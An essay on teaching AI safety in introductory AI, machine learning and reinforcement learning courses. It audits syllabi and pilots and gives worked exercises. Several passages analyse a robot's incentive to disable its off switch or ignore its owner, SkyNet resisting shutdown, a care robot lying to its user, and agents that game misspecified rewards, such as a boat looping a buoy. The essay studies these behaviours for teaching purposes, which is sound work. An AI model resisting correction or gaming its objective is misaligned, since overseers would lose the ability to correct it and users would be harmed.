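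Some embedded ethics modules already cover safety questions. In 2025, Michael Pope, a fellow in the Harvard programme, led a class in the AI planning course on a self-driving car that dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet while trying to pull over. Students discussed how to design and train systems for situations nobody predicted. These programmes seem to have no modules on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Such a module would need both a specialist who can explain the technical evidence and someone used to leading discussions about what to do under deep uncertainty.

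## Introductory AI: teaching what goes wrong with a fixed objective

Introductory AI is the easiest core course in which to teach wrong objectives, because nearly every technique in it starts from an objective that somebody has already written down. A route finder receives a cost for each road and looks for the cheapest path. A chess program receives a value for winning. The agent in a Markov decision process receives a reward after each step and looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total. Students solve versions of one problem all term:

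choose the action a that maximises E[U(a)]

U(a) is the value of the outcome of action a, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The exercises supply U, so a student can get top marks without asking whether it is the right objective.

### The textbook's criticism of its own model

The standard textbook for these courses is Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The fourth edition, released in 2020, seems to be the latest, and the publisher still listed it in June 2026.

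In the opening chapter of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig use "standard model" to mean giving a machine a fully specified objective, and they say it is probably the wrong model in the long run. It works for tasks that come with an objective built in, such as chess or finding shortest paths, but driving is not one of them. A car whose only objective was to avoid injury would stay in the garage, because every journey carries some risk.

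A teacher can turn this into a search exercise. Suppose a motorway takes 20 minutes and carries two units of risk, while a back road takes 30 minutes and carries one. If the car chooses the route that minimizes time plus w times risk, it should take the motorway when w is below 10 and the back road when w is above 10. The algorithm finds the best route for any w, but students can't use it to find out which w the passengers would choose.

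Russell and Norvig argue that even a chess machine is no longer safe once it can act beyond the board. If winning is its only objective, it might logically blackmail its opponent or bribe the audience to make noise while the opponent is thinking. Researchers can reset such a system in the laboratory and correct its objective, but a deployed system may already have done harm by the time the fault appears. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell predicts that the standard model will become steadily less tenable in real applications because objectives are difficult to specify completely and correctly.

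The book proposes instead a machine that pursues people's objectives while remaining uncertain what they are. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission, to learn from what people do and to let them stop it. But Russell and Norvig admit that almost all the technical material in the book, like almost all AI research so far, stays within the standard model. They name four later chapters that go beyond it. The chapter numbers differ in the Global Edition, so a reading list copied from one edition may not match the other.

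| US edition | Global Edition | What the chapter adds |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | Why a machine that is unsure of the objective has a reason to leave its off switch working |
| 18 | 17 | Assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose objective it does not know |
| 22 | 23 | Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from people's choices |
| 27 | 28 | Why people's choices are an imperfect guide to what they want, and why they may not want anything consistent |

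The section on unknown preferences takes up about four of the more than 1,100 pages in the Global Edition. An instructor who assigns readings by technique could easily skip it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) derives the result about the off switch from a simple model. A robot is designed to produce value for a person, whatever that turns out to be. It is considering an action but does not know what the action is worth to the person. It can act immediately, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

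Suppose a household robot could clear out a garage. With probability 0.6 the owner wants the space, and the clearance is worth +10. With probability 0.4 the boxes contain family photographs, and it is worth −10. If the owner knows which is true and decides correctly, the three choices have these expected values:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching off: 0
- deferring to the owner: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

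Deferring is better than acting by 4, the expected loss that the owner prevents (0.4 × 10). The robot defers because the owner's decision carries information about what the robot is trying to maximise, so it doesn't need a separate rule to obey.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value. In the garage, Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. For a person who always decides correctly, they prove that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

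The second condition is slightly stricter than the textbook's summary, in which a machine has a positive incentive to allow a switch-off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. Students should learn that the uncertainty has to include the possibility of doing harm. Suppose the clearance is worth either +5 or +15, with equal probability. The robot is uncertain, but the owner would allow the clearance in either case, so acting and deferring are each worth 10 and Δ is zero.

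A robot that follows the standard model and is certain that the clearance is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring to a perfect owner. If there is any chance that the owner will press the switch by mistake, the robot does better by disabling the switch. No one has to program it to want to survive, because it can't collect the 10 points while it is off.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability p, whichever kind of boxes the garage contains. The robot then collects the +10 only when the owner correctly allows a good clearance, and suffers the −10 when the owner wrongly allows a bad one:

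deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

At p = 0.4, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting. Above p = 0.4, the robot does better by ignoring the owner. If the owner decides by coin toss (p = 0.5), deferring is worth only 1, because the off switch is then random and gives the robot no information.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot's own plan is wrong. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the two numbers are equal for any robot that would otherwise act, as the next table shows.

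| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect person | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |

So the robot defers only to people who are wrong less often than it is. Sometimes we want this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the table also shows why the game does not prove safety in general. As a robot learns more, it becomes more confident and has less reason to accept correction.

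Unequal stakes change the answer a lot. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that an action is worth +10, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it is worth −500, acting has an expected value of 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. Deferring to a person who errs with probability p has an expected value of 9.9 − 14.9p, so the robot should defer if p is below about 34 per cent. This makes a good homework question, because most students will probably expect the robot to act when it is 99 per cent sure.

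The original paper uses a more realistic kind of error, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that the person allows the action is

π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person decides wrongly about 48 per cent of the time when the action is worth +1 or −1, 27 per cent of the time at +10 or −10, and under 1 per cent of the time at +50 or −50. If the robot's belief about U also follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive becomes

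Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's decision depends on how good the action is. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the interruptions were random. Students in an introductory class can understand the table without this formula.

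### Assumptions and objections

The garage calculation depends on four assumptions: the robot is trying to produce value for the owner, its probabilities are sensible, the owner can judge the action, and asking does not burden the owner. The last assumption is the easiest to relax. If the time and annoyance of each question subtract 4 points, deferring to a perfect owner is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and no longer has an advantage.

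Designers can't solve the problem by making robots as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives noisy evidence about its customers' preferences, and it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that level strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Overconfidence is worse for safety. If a programmer's mistake leaves the robot certain that clearing garages is good, it has no doubts for the owner to resolve, so the argument for deferring fails. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of such mistakes to future work.

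They also point out that the robot in the model can learn only from the person's decision. Suppose the garage robot could disable its switch, read an inventory of the boxes and then decide. If the inventory is accurate, this plan is worth 6, while deferring to an owner who errs one time in ten is worth 5. The robot would do better to disable the switch, even though it is uncertain and the owner is fairly reliable. I think this is the most important limitation to teach, because a capable system will usually have other sources of information.

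Other researchers have objected to the mathematics. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the assumptions of normally distributed beliefs and this particular pattern of error typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, and leaves the basic argument intact. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that the original is not fully developed in game-theoretic terms, and that a later version, a Bayesian game with incomplete information, is more rigorous but artificial. It proposes instead a signalling game, in which one player's move reveals something the other does not know, and it considers people with limited rationality and options that they cannot compare. If the owner can't say whether the space or the photographs matter more, the robot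 may have no correct decision to wait for.

The off-switch game also lasts for only one decision. Assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, last for many steps. The person and the robot share a reward that only the person knows, and the robot learns about it from what the person does.

Students who know Bayes' rule can work through one such step. Suppose the robot sees the owner carry a box back into the garage. Owners who want to keep their boxes do this 80 per cent of the time, and owners who want the space do it 20 per cent of the time. The probability that the owner wants the clearance falls from 0.6 to (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.27. Acting is now worth about −4.5, while asking a perfect owner is still worth 2.7. A robot with a fixed objective would not learn from the owner's action and would clear the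 box too.

### What courses do with the criticism

Students encounter the criticism of fixed objectives mainly through the textbook, if at all. An AI course at MIT (2026) assigns reading on constraint satisfaction in the first week and makes the textbook's first two chapters optional. San José State requires the textbook's fourth edition this autumn, but its learning outcomes on search, games, reinforcement learning and machine learning are all technical, so students there may have the book but no reason to read the criticism.

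Berkeley's introductory course, CS188, matters here because Russell teaches at Berkeley and other universities copy the course's material. The catalogue entry reproduced in Wesley's *CS 188 Discussion Notes* (2025) covers topics from search and game playing to robotics and language understanding. A course description from autumn 2022, *CS 188 Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, lists a specific emphasis on statistical and decision-theoretic modelling. Neither mentions safety or the choice of objectives. Descriptions this short could omit a lecture on the subject, so an instructor who wants to borrow from CS188 should ask the current staff what they teach about it and whether they grade it.

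Assignments may be a bigger obstacle than lectures. *CSE150B* (Gao, 2026) describes a ten-week course with no safety topic and five programming assignments: Gridworld, 2048, Blackjack, Gomoku and Sudoku. Autumn 2025 homework for Stanford's CS221 included a mountain-car problem and Pac-Man. These are good exercises for learning algorithms, but each is an artificial task with a built-in objective, the one kind of task for which Russell and Norvig think the standard model is adequate. Students who complete them get a lot of practice trusting the objective they are given.

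The introductory AI course at Wisconsin covers safety in its lectures, but late. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Ethics and Trust in AI, continued* (2025) is the 40th lecture, given five days before the final exam. The previous class had covered fairness, fake content, privacy and robustness, and this one ended with AI safety, after memorisation and copyright. According to the slides, students would get a list of topics excluded from the exam if more than half of them completed the course evaluation. If safety was on that list, few students will have revised it. The spring schedule, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *CS540 Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), assigns textbook readings by topic, and those from language models to convolutional networks include nothing from the opening chapter.

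The off-switch game would fit better earlier in the course. The textbook's section on unknown preferences comes directly after the one on the value of information, which teaches students to calculate how much learning a fact first would improve a decision. This value is never negative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their result as exactly analogous. In the garage example, the owner's knowledge is worth 4. George Mason University (2026) schedules uncertainty and utilities in the fourth week of its course and decision networks in the tenth, and the game would fit into either class without any new mathematics.

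For a short graded question, students could receive new probabilities and stakes, find the error rate at which the robot should stop deferring, and name one assumption that fails for the toddler in the car.

### Case studies from films

In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), Burton, Koenig and colleagues made an early proposal for changing the introductory course. They wanted one or more lectures in which students discuss the ethical issues AI raises, learn three ethical theories (duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics) and apply them to a case. An instructor short of time could cover all of this in one lecture and assign another case as group homework.

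Burton and colleagues' proposal is about ethics, but two of their three cases also concern fixed objectives. In the film *Robot & Frank*, a care robot's top priority is the health of a retired jewel thief. It lies to him to make him eat well, and it agrees to help with a burglary because planning one keeps him active. In *Terminator 2*, the defence system SkyNet starts a nuclear war when its makers try to switch it off. Burton and colleagues ask what constraints could have prevented this. They conclude that the system's power was more of a problem than its intelligence, because its makers could not anticipate what it would do in untested circumstances.

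Students can easily discuss a film and agree that SkyNet was a bad idea without learning anything about objectives. The three theories don't help much with this. A student can use each one to explain why theft is wrong and still not see that the care robot stole because its designers rewarded only health. Burton and colleagues do provide a useful link when they note that computer scientists use "utility" as a proxy for what is good, often without reflection. An instructor could follow the *Terminator 2* clip with the off-switch game and ask which of SkyNet's beliefs would have to change for it to leave the switch alone.

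Burton and colleagues did not test their suggestions in a class. Their advice also predates the current edition of the textbook. The third edition covered the ethics and risks of AI only briefly, in a late chapter. An instructor can now assign the current edition's criticism of fixed objectives in the first week, and students may already have the book.

### The redesign at Washington Bothell

The University of Washington Bothell rebuilt its introductory course, CSS 382, in spring 2026. According to *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, the instructor, Yusuf Pisan, was mainly responding to chatbots that could complete most of the assignments. He kept the projects on search, games and reinforcement learning, removed the exams, required students to use AI, and planned a strand in which they would build a language model from scratch. The class had 46 students and ran for ten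 weeks.

The course did include graded work on wrong objectives, in the first week. Students played *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player acts as a machine that makes paperclips and ends up consuming everything else. They then wrote two to three pages connecting the game to five ideas. The first two were instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources, and the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. The others were value alignment and specification gaming, the limits of human oversight, and whether a machine that perfectly fulfils its objective can be evil. A game suits this material because students do the maximising themselves, and many will have made the harmful choices before they read the name for them.

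In the ethics sequence, students held three group exercises in weeks two to four, on instructors' use of AI, students' use of AI, and how to grade a course in which everyone uses it. In the first, they wrote a "Student Bill of AI Rights", which requires an instructor to disclose any use of AI, let students appeal an AI grade to a human, and solve any AI-generated problem before assigning it. A chatbot had written the exercise and supplied all three rights as examples, so Pisan does not claim that the students invented them. These discussions are worthwhile in a computing class, but an audit should not count them as safety teaching.

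Pisan never taught the language-model strand. Class time ran short in the second half of the term, so he gave those weeks to team projects and kept only an optional reading from the strand. The paperclip assignment was unaffected because it came earlier. Pisan listed Russell and Norvig as the textbook in both 2023 and 2026, but he says neither offering really followed it. Anyone surveying syllabi by their listed textbooks would therefore have credited the course with covering the book's criticism of fixed objectives, which students may never have read.

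Pisan makes no claims about what students learned. The median overall rating was 3.8, compared with 3.9 in 2023, and an index of challenge and engagement fell from 5.1 to 4.2. Too much changed between the two years for these figures to show anything about the paperclip assignment. Some students complained about the instructor's reliance on AI, and one wrote that it felt like "being taught by Claude".

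Their work on grading is more useful to a teacher planning safety material. Pisan asked groups to design a fair policy for a course like theirs, and most proposed some form of supervised test. The rules required students to write reflections in their own voice, but a chatbot can write a plausible reflection on instrumental convergence. A teacher who borrows the assignment could keep the game and the paper, then give a ten-minute quiz in class asking students to find faults in a new objective.

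## General machine learning: modules that have been tried

In a general machine learning course, the fixed objective is usually a loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. Students minimise one in almost every assignment, so the course offers many opportunities to teach what a bad objective does, but few published modules use them. The three pilots with the fullest reports all teach ethics, one together with policy, and cover safety only in passing.

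### A policy game after the final exam

*Educating a Responsible AI Workforce* (Weichert and Eldardiry, 2025) describes two 75-minute classes that replaced a single ethics lecture in a graduate machine learning course at Virginia Tech in autumn 2024. Weichert, the teaching assistant, taught both. In the first class, students discussed self-driving cars, TikTok's data collection and AI-generated falsehoods, and tried to make ChatGPT malfunction or invent facts. They also ranked six ethical principles and compared their ranking with how often each principle appears in 84 published guidelines.

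The second class introduced students to AI regulation in China, the European Union and the United States, then had them play a game called Congress vs. Evil Inc. Some students lead a technology company, some sit in Congress, and the rest are voters. In each round, Congress considers one proposed rule. The company's leaders hand out a limited number of bribe cards, and a member must vote against the rule if the bribe exceeds the threshold on her card. Before voting, members question the company's chief executive, played by the instructor. The voters can then remove one member. The company wins if it blocks the most important rule in the scenario.

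One of the three scenarios is about safety and includes proposals to require a manual override in self-driving cars and a rigorous inspection before release. Students need no preparation, and they can see how a rule that voters want might still fail. But they can play without knowing any machine learning, and Weichert and Eldardiry concede that the module fell short of connecting ethics and policy to the technical content.

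Seventeen students answered a survey before the module and 13 answered one after it. The share who felt able to discuss AI regulation with their peers rose from 41 to 62 per cent. The share interested in a career in AI policy rose from 18 to 38 per cent, or from three students to five. The share who felt confident about implementing AI policies in their work rose from 59 to 69 per cent, although the number of students fell from ten to nine. Because the surveys were anonymous, nobody can tell whether students changed their minds or the less interested ones had stopped coming.

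General attitudes to AI ethics hardly changed. Weichert and Eldardiry take this as evidence that students form such attitudes mainly by using AI tools, but an ineffective module would produce the same result.

Weichert and Eldardiry held their module after the final exam so that students could draw on the whole course without worrying about revision. The module had no graded work, and nobody took attendance. Only 20 to 30 of the 40 enrolled students came to each class. Weichert and Eldardiry recommend adding an attendance check or an assignment. Holding the module before the exam and including it on the exam would probably raise attendance more.

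### Ethics questions in every homework

In spring 2024, Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari spread ethics material throughout a graduate course at the University of Colorado Boulder, as described in *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (2025). They added ethics questions to four homework assignments, lectures on explainability and fairness, and a team project. When students learned nearest-neighbour classification, for example, they predicted breast cancer survival and then discussed whether the model would work in real healthcare settings and for different groups of patients. In the project, teams detected depression from recorded speech, assessed how much personal information their system could leak, and tried methods for reducing bias.

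The researchers offered 86 students bonus points to take a survey in the first and last weeks. Thirty-eight answered the first, 66 the second, and 33 both. Students rated 28 statements about ethical design, and the ratings did not change significantly. They also wrote three short essays about hypothetical systems. The researchers scored how deeply each essay treated the themes it raised, from 0 for no mention to 3 for an analysis of tensions or trade-offs. The average score rose from 1.40 to 1.60, and the 33 students who answered both surveys gained an average of 0.285 points.

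These essays are better evidence than a satisfaction survey, because students had to find the problems themselves. But the study had no comparison group, and a term of ordinary machine learning would probably also improve students' essays about a machine learning system. Jayapal and colleagues could not tell whether students had used chatbots for the essays, and they do not say whether the scorers knew which essays came from the end of term.

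They also left fairness out of the main results, because pairs of scorers gave it the same depth score only about half the time. This may have removed some safety content too. One essay question described a model trained on lung X-rays from a single private hospital, for use by radiologists in a variety of settings. A good answer would point out that the model may fail on images unlike those it was trained on (distribution shift). The fairness category included concerns about unrepresentative training data, so some of the best answers may not have counted. In the remaining scores, answers to this question showed less depth than answers to the essay question on mental health.

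Students rated the homework questions slightly less helpful than the lectures (2.30 out of 3, compared with 2.47 for the lecture on explainability). The difference was not significant, so it doesn't give a reason to prefer lectures.

### The layer that technical courses leave out

*Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts*, by Yaniv Yacoby of Wellesley College, argues more fully for what such material should cover. It applies the three layers of bias to the models American courts use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. At the top layer, a model can be equally accurate for Black and white defendants and still wrongly label more of the Black defendants as dangerous. At the middle layer, re-arrest records partly reflect whom the police choose to watch, so a model trained on them does not simply predict who will commit a crime. The base layer concerns whether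 a court should use such a prediction at all, which some legal scholars argue is unconstitutional.

Yacoby then considers where each layer could fit into existing courses. A course about working with data can introduce the middle layer when students clean a data set or find a variable that acts as a proxy for race. A course organised around tasks, such as classification, can introduce the top layer when students choose a metric. Courses that derive a few methods in depth often contain little ethics. The base layer has no obvious place in any of these courses, which is why it ends up in non-technical ones.

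According to Yacoby, this separation hides how technical beliefs can support ethical ones. For example, the common but mistaken belief that large neural networks learn from data without human influence supports treating a prediction in court as a neutral fact about the defendant. Recent theory relates large networks to kernel regression, in which a designer chooses a function, the kernel, that determines how the model combines past cases to make a new prediction. (The match is exact only for idealised, infinitely wide networks.) A student who understands this can see that a prediction depends on somebody's assumptions about which defendants resemble one another. Yacoby compares the belief in neutral networks to the eugenics movement, whose statisticians also claimed to be objective.

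I think the argument shows that the mathematics matters to the base layer, but not that it can settle the question there. A judge could accept that people choose the kernel and still prefer the model's prediction to her own guess. An answer to her has to come from law or moral philosophy. Yacoby accepts that the course can't replace teaching by social scientists and humanists, and hopes to teach a later version with them.

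One exercise near the end of the course covers maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Students see that in regression this minimises average error and so favours the majority. They then add a latent variable, which represents something the data do not record, and check whether this solves the problem.

A small example shows why the answer is not obvious. Suppose 90 patients need 10 units of a drug and 10 patients need 20, and the hospital's model predicts one dose for everybody. If errors follow a normal distribution, maximum likelihood gives the mean, 11 units. Most patients then get one unit too many, while the minority get nine too few. Now add a latent variable for the type of patient. The fitted model has two types, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the expected dose for a new patient of unknown type is

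0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11

The average prediction has not changed, but the hospital can now see that no patient needs 11 units and that it should find out a patient's type before giving the drug.

The course was an elective with 16 students, three meetings a week, seven homework assignments and no exams. Twelve students answered Yacoby's survey. All 12 agreed that the mathematics had improved their understanding of the ethics, and nine agreed that the ethics had improved their understanding of the mathematics. They knew their answers would inform a paper describing the approach to other teachers, which may have made their answers more favorable. Yacoby acknowledges that the evaluation had no control group and no long-term follow-up. The textbook, slides and homework are online, so another instructor could use the exercise without adopting the whole course.

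### Ten questions for a machine learning project

In *Integrating Ethics within Machine-Learning Courses*, Saltz and colleagues counted syllabi and also wrote questions for students to ask about their own projects. Data Science PM's *10 data science ethics questions* lists ten questions with short explanations. It doesn't sort them into stages, but they can be grouped fairly naturally by when a team first has to answer them.

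| Stage | Questions, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Planning | Which laws apply? Who is accountable for harm? |
| Collecting data | Could this use of the data infringe anyone's legal rights? Could linking data sets reveal who people are? Did the people who supplied the data intend this use? Are the data valid for the purpose? |
| Building the model | Is there bias in the data or the model? Did the builders' own choices add bias, for example in the metric they optimised? How transparent does the model need to be? |
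| Using the results | How might people misread the results, and what would prevent it? |

In a pilot with 85 students, Saltz and colleagues found that the questions helped students identify and articulate ethical issues in their projects. This is not surprising, since the questions gave students a list of issues. A harder test would be whether the same students thought of such issues a year later without the list.

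None of the ten questions is directly about what happens if the inputs change after launch, who might attack the system, or how anybody would stop it. The two closest to safety are about whether the data suit the purpose and about the builders' choices.

Students can easily answer broad questions with broad statements, so assignments need narrower questions. The worksheet in Towards Data Science's *Ethical Storyboarding for Machine Learning* includes a system that reads handwritten medical records. Students have to describe at least one change to the dataset that would reduce its bias, and the sample answer is to collect handwriting from doctors. An instructor can narrow a question about the builders' choice of metric in the same way.

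### A spam filter with one new question

Suppose students already train a logistic regression model to recognise spam. They minimise the cross-entropy loss over n emails:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for spam and 0 for a real message, and p is the model's probability that the message is spam. Students report the model's accuracy, then repeat the experiment with a second classifier. The instructor replaces the second experiment with this question, worth eight marks:

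*A company deletes every message whose probability of being spam is above a cut-off.*

1. *Losing a real message costs a user 10 points, and receiving a spam message costs 1. Compare cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.91 by accuracy and by total cost. (2 marks)*
2. *Name a difference in harm that both the loss and these costs leave out. Why can't the company fix it by retraining on the same labels? (3 marks)*
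3. *The company retrains the filter to minimise complaints from users. How could complaints fall while the service gets worse? Propose a check. (3 marks)*

The test set might contain 600 real messages and 400 spam messages, with these results:

| Cut-off | Real messages deleted | Spam delivered | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 96.0% | 220 |
| 0.91 | 4 | 60 | 93.6% | 100 |

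The less accurate filter does less than half as much harm. The cut-off of 0.91 comes from comparing the expected harm of deleting and delivering a message. If p is the probability that the message is spam, deleting it does 10 × (1 − p) units of harm on average and delivering it does p, so deletion is better only when p is above 10/11. In other cases, it is better to accept more false alarms. Fritzler (2015) points out that a bank probably tunes its fraud detection to question too many card payments, because a few extra phone calls cost less than a missed fraud.

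A full answer to part 2 might be: "The penalty for deleting any real message is 10 points, but losing a job offer is much worse than losing a newsletter. The labels record only whether a message is spam, so the filter can't learn to protect the job offer. The company would have to collect data on importance, or stop deleting messages." For part 3, a student might write: "Users complain about spam they see, but not about real messages they never received. A filter that deletes more of everything could therefore get fewer complaints. The company could ask staff to check a random sample of deleted messages, though they would be reading private mail."

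For part 1, students get one mark for the correct costs and one for preferring the higher cut-off. The other parts use an adapted version of the four-point scale from the Boulder pilot.

| Marks | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names no relevant difference | Gives no way for the service to get worse |
| 1 | Notes that some real messages matter more | Notes that the filter could delete real messages |
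| 2 | Also explains why the labels can't show this | Also explains why lost messages cause no complaints |
| 3 | Also names the new data or design the company needs | Also proposes a check and names one of its costs |

Jayapal and colleagues' scorers had trouble agreeing, so the teaching assistants should first mark the same 20 answers separately and then settle any differences.

A chatbot could answer all three parts, so an instructor could award the marks for part 3 based on a conversation with the student. *6.390 Introduction to Machine Learning* (Kaelbling, Booth and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable format from MIT's machine learning course. Students work in pairs in weekly labs and can discuss their work with an instructor when they finish. The instructor could change the objective on the spot, for example to the share of delivered messages that users open. A student who has understood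 the problem should see that the filter could then delete dull but important messages, such as tax notices.

### Small classes and little safety

The three pilots had too few students to show much about the average class. The Virginia Tech and Wellesley pilots relied on students' ratings of themselves and the teaching, and only the Boulder pilot scored students' work. In all three, people who designed the material also evaluated it. Weichert's research is on AI ethics and policy education, so an instructor who reluctantly agreed to teach the same slides would probably get weaker results.

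Safety comes up only in scattered pieces: the self-driving car rules, the X-ray essay, and a question in Yacoby's unit on uncertainty about what to do with patients unlike those in the data. There are no exercises on deliberately altered images, though these fit better in a deep learning course.

Smaller efforts are also mainly about bias. Ethics Lab's *Probing the Biases and Ethics of Machine Learning* describes a workshop at Vanderbilt that opened with a case study of biased hiring at Amazon. Santa Clara University's *On Ethics and Machine Learning an Educational Experiment* describes a machine learning class that gave several dozen students a practical lesson in applied ethics, perhaps without their realising it. If so, a survey asking them what they had learned about ethics would have missed much of it, though a test might not have.

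### What a stronger trial would need

A large course could run a much better trial of the spam question by randomly assigning it to half the students and giving the rest the original second experiment. Some students would share answers, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. After the trial, the students who did the original experiment could try the new question too.

The Boulder results give a rough idea of how many students this would take. The gain of 0.285 points among the 33 students had a standard deviation of about 0.64, judging by the published test statistic. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two groups, each group needs roughly

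16 × (0.64 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 164 students

That makes 328 students in all, about ten times as many as in Boulder's before-and-after comparison. One homework question may well have a smaller effect than a term of ethics material, and detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many students. Several universities could pool their classes, which would also show whether the question works for instructors who did not write it.

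The outcome measure should be a supervised exam question several weeks later, in which students explain how a system they have not seen before could score well on its objective and still fail at its purpose. The markers should not know which homework each student did, and the researchers should publish their marking scheme before the exam so that they cannot later drop a category whose results they dislike. *AI Governance in Higher Education* also calls for rigorous assessment, but the outcomes it lists, such as ethical reasoning and the quality of governance documents, would not directly measure this skill.

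The exam should also test the technical material that the new question replaced. Saltz and colleagues say their example modules teach ethics without sacrificing core content, but none of the three pilots compared students' technical results with those of a class without the ethics material. In the spam trial, a question on choosing between two classifiers would show whether students learned less by skipping the second experiment.

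## Reinforcement learning: exercises on misspecified rewards

Safety material is easier to add to reinforcement learning than to any other core course, because students can write an objective, train an agent on it and watch it fail. An agent with a bad reward may drive in circles, and the student who wrote the reward can often work out why in a few minutes. In a general machine learning course, a bad loss function may produce only a slightly odd table of results. Reinforcement learning courses also teach the mathematics students need to predict these failures.

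An agent's return is its total reward over time, and the agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected return. Most courses give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a point today. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task never ends, and it often makes learning more stable. The choice of γ also affects which behaviour is best, which students can easily miss if they see it as just a technical setting.

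### The loop and the finish line

Suppose a designer wants a boat to finish a race. Finishing earns 10 points and ends the episode, which is one run of the task. The designer also places a buoy beside the start, worth 1 point per touch, to give the boat some early practice at steering. The boat can touch the buoy immediately and then again every second step. If it heads for the finish instead, its 10 points arrive after a delay of five steps. The two plans have these returns:

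loop = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ²)

finish = 10 × γ⁵

| Discount factor | Loop | Finish | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.96 | 1.68 | Loop |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 5.90 | Finish |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 7.74 | Loop |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 9.51 | Loop |

Circling for a while and then finishing is never better than both plans, because its return is a weighted average of the two.

The boat should finish only if γ is between about 0.74 and 0.92. Below that range, the prize is discounted too heavily over five steps to be worth pursuing. Above it, future rewards count for so much that collecting single points forever is worth more than the prize. Instructors should ask students for a prediction before they calculate, since many will expect a more far-sighted boat to be better at finishing.

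Some students will want to fix this just by setting γ to 0.9, which works only while the finish is close. If the delay grows from five steps to seven, finishing is worth 4.78 and the boat goes back to circling. Others will raise the prize to 14 points, which is enough at γ = 0.95. If a colleague later changed γ to 0.99 without changing the reward, the boat would circle again, because the prize would then have to be about 53 points.

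Brad Knox makes a similar point about discounting in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture for the University of Texas at Austin's reinforcement learning course. He separates the discount that defines the problem from the one the learning algorithm uses, and recommends no discount in the problem definition for tasks that end. That advice assumes a sound reward, because without discounting there is no upper limit on the reward the boat can collect by looping.

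Removing the buoy corrects the objective, but the boat then gets no reward until it happens to finish. Random moves will probably get it to the finish line in a race this short but may never do so in a long one, which is why designers add intermediate rewards.

The exercise also teaches students to diagnose why an agent fails. A boat trained at γ = 0.9 may still circle because it found the buoy early and has hardly ever reached the finish. This looks the same as the failure at γ = 0.95. Students can tell the two apart by calculating the optimal policy with value iteration, which the course already teaches. The reward is wrong if the optimal policy also circles; otherwise, the agent has not learned enough.

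### Rewarding progress without paying for circles

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add intermediate rewards safely. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its normal reward R plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

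The agent gains points for moving to a better state and loses them if it goes back. Most faulty bonuses lack the penalty for going back. Klassen (2016), in slides for a Toronto course that share the paper's title, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns a bonus of 3 for each step towards its goal. It earns 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it gains a point every time it goes forward and back. Randløv and Alstrøm had reported this problem in practice in 1998. Their simulated bicycle received a bonus for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

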